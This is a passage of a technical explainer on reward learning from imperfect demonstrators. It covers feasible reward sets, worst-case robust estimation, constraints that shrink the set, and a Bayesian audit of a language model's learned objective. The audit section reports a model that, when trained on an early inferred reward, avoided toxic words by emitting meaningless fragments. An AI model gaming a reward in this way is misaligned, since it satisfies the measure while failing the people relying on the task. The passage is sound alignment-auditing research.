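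The resulting reward treats every departure from the expert's behaviour as equally bad, so maximising it comes close to plain imitation. Lazzati and Metelli show this in a 10-by-10 grid where the expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. The new environment reverses the arrow actions, so "right" moves the agent left. The centroid's policy was quite similar to the policy whose occupancy is closest to the expert's. Under both, the agent tries to repeat the expert's actions, but the centroid gives all the visited cells equal importance. If the expert pressed "right" only to get somewhere, repeating it is a mistake, though the agent can still collect the full reward by waiting in the cell where the expert stopped. The simulations compare behaviour and don't measure returns under a true reward.

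Lazzati and Metelli also derive centroids for noisy experts. Under the maximum-entropy model, the centroid is the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, a reward that van der Laan and colleagues showed fits any behaviour perfectly. One careful and two careless demonstrators together play a1 30% of the time, so the centroid gives Δ = log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, the same as the maximum-likelihood estimate. Averaging over a feasible set doesn't help if the set is based on a wrong model of the demonstrators.

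They give no such formula for a group with tolerances. The average was easy to find in the interval because only one number was unknown, but a larger problem would require sampling from the set. The existing formulas also need a separate entry for every state, which restricts them to small problems.

### Preparing for the worst reward

Whether a feasible set is small enough depends on its intended use. In an earlier paper, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe each problem by its feedback and its application. The feedback is anything that restricts the reward, such as a demonstrator with a tolerance or a statement that one policy is better than another. The application is a set of options with a loss for each option under each reward. They choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss and call that loss the uninformativeness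 of the feedback for the application.

In the two-action data, the uninformativeness is 0.1 if the application is to choose how to act. If the application is to estimate Δ, the best estimate is the midpoint of the interval, 0.444, which could be wrong by up to 0.556. The demonstrations therefore nearly determine which action to take but provide little information about how much the choice matters. If playing a1 also incurred a penalty of 0.5, the worst-case rule would play it 45% of the time, and its worst regret would rise to 0.275.

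This is more useful than a stricter standard that Lazzati and Metelli criticise, which requires the same choice to be best under every feasible reward. Positive tolerances never rule out a ranking of policies, so a group without an expert could never meet that standard. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the difference with two candidate rewards. Under the first, a1 is better by 1, and under the second, a2 is better by a small amount x. They mistakenly recommend playing each action half the time, which would lose 0.5 under the first reward. Their own rule gives a1 a probability of 1/(1 + x), which is again 90% if x is 0.111.

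When the inferred reward will be handed to someone else to maximise, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set. Suppose only two rewards are possible. One gives 1 to a1, 0 to a2 and 0.5 to a3, and the other swaps the values of a1 and a2. Maximising the wrong one loses 1. A reward that makes a3 the best action limits the loss to 0.5, but neither candidate nor any average of the two does this.

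Finding the worst-case policy is computationally hard in general. The algorithm in the paper, Rob-ReL, therefore answers a narrower question, namely how much more one given policy earns than another. It works in three steps:

1. Estimate from data how the demonstrators and the two policies behave and, for each demonstrator, where actions lead.
2. Find the lowest and highest possible difference in return between the two policies over all feasible rewards.
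3. Report the midpoint as the estimate and half the distance between the two extremes as the largest possible error.

With high probability, Rob-ReL's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen amount, and the data and computing time it needs grow polynomially with the size of the problem. This guarantee requires some reward to satisfy every constraint by a positive margin ξ. No gap can be negative, so a demonstrator whom the observer declares exactly optimal, with a tolerance of zero, always violates this condition. The guarantee still covers groups of imperfect demonstrators. If the feedback consists only of demonstrations, ξ equals the smallest tolerance, because a constant reward makes every gap zero. The bound on the data needed grows in proportion to 1/ξ², so reducing the smallest tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by a hundred.

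Lazzati and Metelli tested Rob-ReL on a simulated three-lane road, where a person called Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. They used it to estimate how much she prefers a policy that always steers right to one that always steers left. The true figure was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the possible figures ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. An arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback could not establish which policy Alice preferred, and a method that returned a single reward would not have shown this. The researchers supplied the exact policies and transition probabilities for simplicity, so the experiment doesn't test the estimation step.

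Risk measures lie between the average and the worst case, and Lazzati and Metelli mention them as a generalisation of the Bayesian approach. One is the average regret over the worst 5% of rewards. In the two-action interval with equal weights, this is 0.083 for always playing a1 and 0.098 for playing it 90% of the time. Even a fairly cautious observer might therefore prefer to always play a1.

### Constraints that shrink the set first

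Extra constraints can make the choice of rule less important. Kim and colleagues propose two. One is a margin against state-action pairs that no demonstrator ever visits. For these pairs, they require the v(s) of their linear program to exceed the action's reward plus the discounted value of the next state by at least δ. They prove that a policy that spends a share q of its time on such pairs then has a gap of at least

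δq − (the smallest tolerance)

under every remaining reward. With a margin of 0.3 and a smallest tolerance of 0.1, a policy that does only untried things must lose at least 0.2.

If δ is no larger than the smallest tolerance, this bound is never positive. The constant reward also remains possible with such a margin. Raising v enough to create the margin everywhere makes each demonstrator appear to lose δ, which the tolerances permit.

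A margin can also exclude the true reward. Suppose there is a third action, a3, that no demonstrator has tried, and the true rewards are 0.45 for a1, 0.05 for a2 and 0.5 for a3. The careful demonstrator earns 0.41, which is 0.09 less than a3 would earn, so a tolerance of 0.1 is correct and the true reward is feasible. But any margin between 0.01 and 0.1 excludes the true reward and keeps the constant one.

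The reopened bridge that no driver knows about is such an untried action. The margin is appropriate only if the demonstrators have collectively tried everything that an optimal policy does. In the portal grid, all twenty demonstrators together meet this condition. With only one demonstrator, the other nineteen portals are untried, and a margin would count against them. A short recording can cause the same problem if it misses a good but rare action.

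The other constraint is the minimum amount by which one demonstrator must beat another. When the careful demonstrator must beat the careless ones by 0.2, as in the earlier example, Δ is at least 0.222, so all three rules always play a1, with no regret under any remaining reward. Any positive minimum would lead to the same choice, so one true comparison between demonstrators is enough to determine the policy here, which the tolerances alone could not do.

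Kim and colleagues also show that these amounts add up along a chain. If Ann beats Ben by at least 0.1 and Ben beats Cara by at least 0.15, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.25 under every remaining reward. This excludes the constant reward and any mixture too close to it. But a large difference between the best and worst policies doesn't identify the best one. If Ann always plays a1 and Cara always plays a3, the chain doesn't determine whether a2 is better than both.

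### A distribution over a language model's objectives

A Bayesian observer doesn't have to declare tolerances, because the likelihood supplies a weight for every reward. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use this approach to investigate what a language model's training has taught it to pursue. They trained a model to avoid offensive text, using a classifier's toxicity score as the reward, so they knew the right answer. Their audit has three stages:

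1. Infer a distribution over rewards. Each reward is a weighted sum of features that the language model computes from a text, and the weights start with a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original. The likelihood assumes that the trained model's answer is better, with a probability that depends on the difference in reward and a fixed temperature.
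2. Add the data in five rounds, record how much the distribution narrows, and use its remaining spread to flag texts on which the inferred reward may be unreliable.
3. Train the original model on the mean of the distribution and compare the result with training on the true reward.

The inferred reward favoured the trained model's answer in 75% of pairs for a model with about one billion parameters, and in 77% for one with eight billion. In a separate test with helpfulness as the objective, both figures were about 73%. The spread also helped find texts that followed prompts with irrelevant keywords inserted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 to 0.88 at separating these from ordinary texts, while the toxicity classifier scored less than 0.6.

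Some of the other diagnostics provide less evidence than they appear to. The spread had a correlation of 0.989 with a text's distance from the training data, but much of this follows from the method, because any weighted sum of a text's features becomes more uncertain the further those features are from average.

Bou and colleagues also treat a narrowing distribution as evidence that ambiguity is disappearing, and suggest that widening would reveal conflicting data. With this likelihood and a Gaussian approximation fitted exactly, however, new data can never widen the distribution of any weight. The distribution would narrow even if a coin toss decided which answer in each pair counted as better. A logarithmic measure of its volume was −196 after one round and −897 after five, with nearly the same accuracy. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same result however one divides the data into rounds,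 so the difference must come from additional data or from the approximation.

A narrow distribution can still be centred on the wrong reward. Suppose one careful and two careless demonstrators, who together play a1 30% of the time, replace the trained model, and a baseline that picks at random replaces the original model. When the two choices in a pair differ, the demonstrators' choice is a1 30% of the time. With a temperature of 1 and a broad prior, the distribution for a1's reward minus a2's after 1,000 pairs is centred near −0.85 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the observer would be almost certain, wrongly, that a2 is better. If the baseline always played a2, the estimate would correctly favour a1. The audit therefore depends on its baseline much as the rule of Kim and colleagues does.

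The training test in stage 3 is the strongest evidence for the method. When trained with the distribution from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing meaningless fragments. With distributions from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This training uses only the mean of the distribution, so it is an on-average choice in Lazzati and Metelli's sense. Bou and colleagues had the true reward to compare against, but an auditor of someone else's model usually would not. That auditor could still notice fragments by reading the new model's answers, but would find it harder to notice that a fluent model had a slightly wrong objective.
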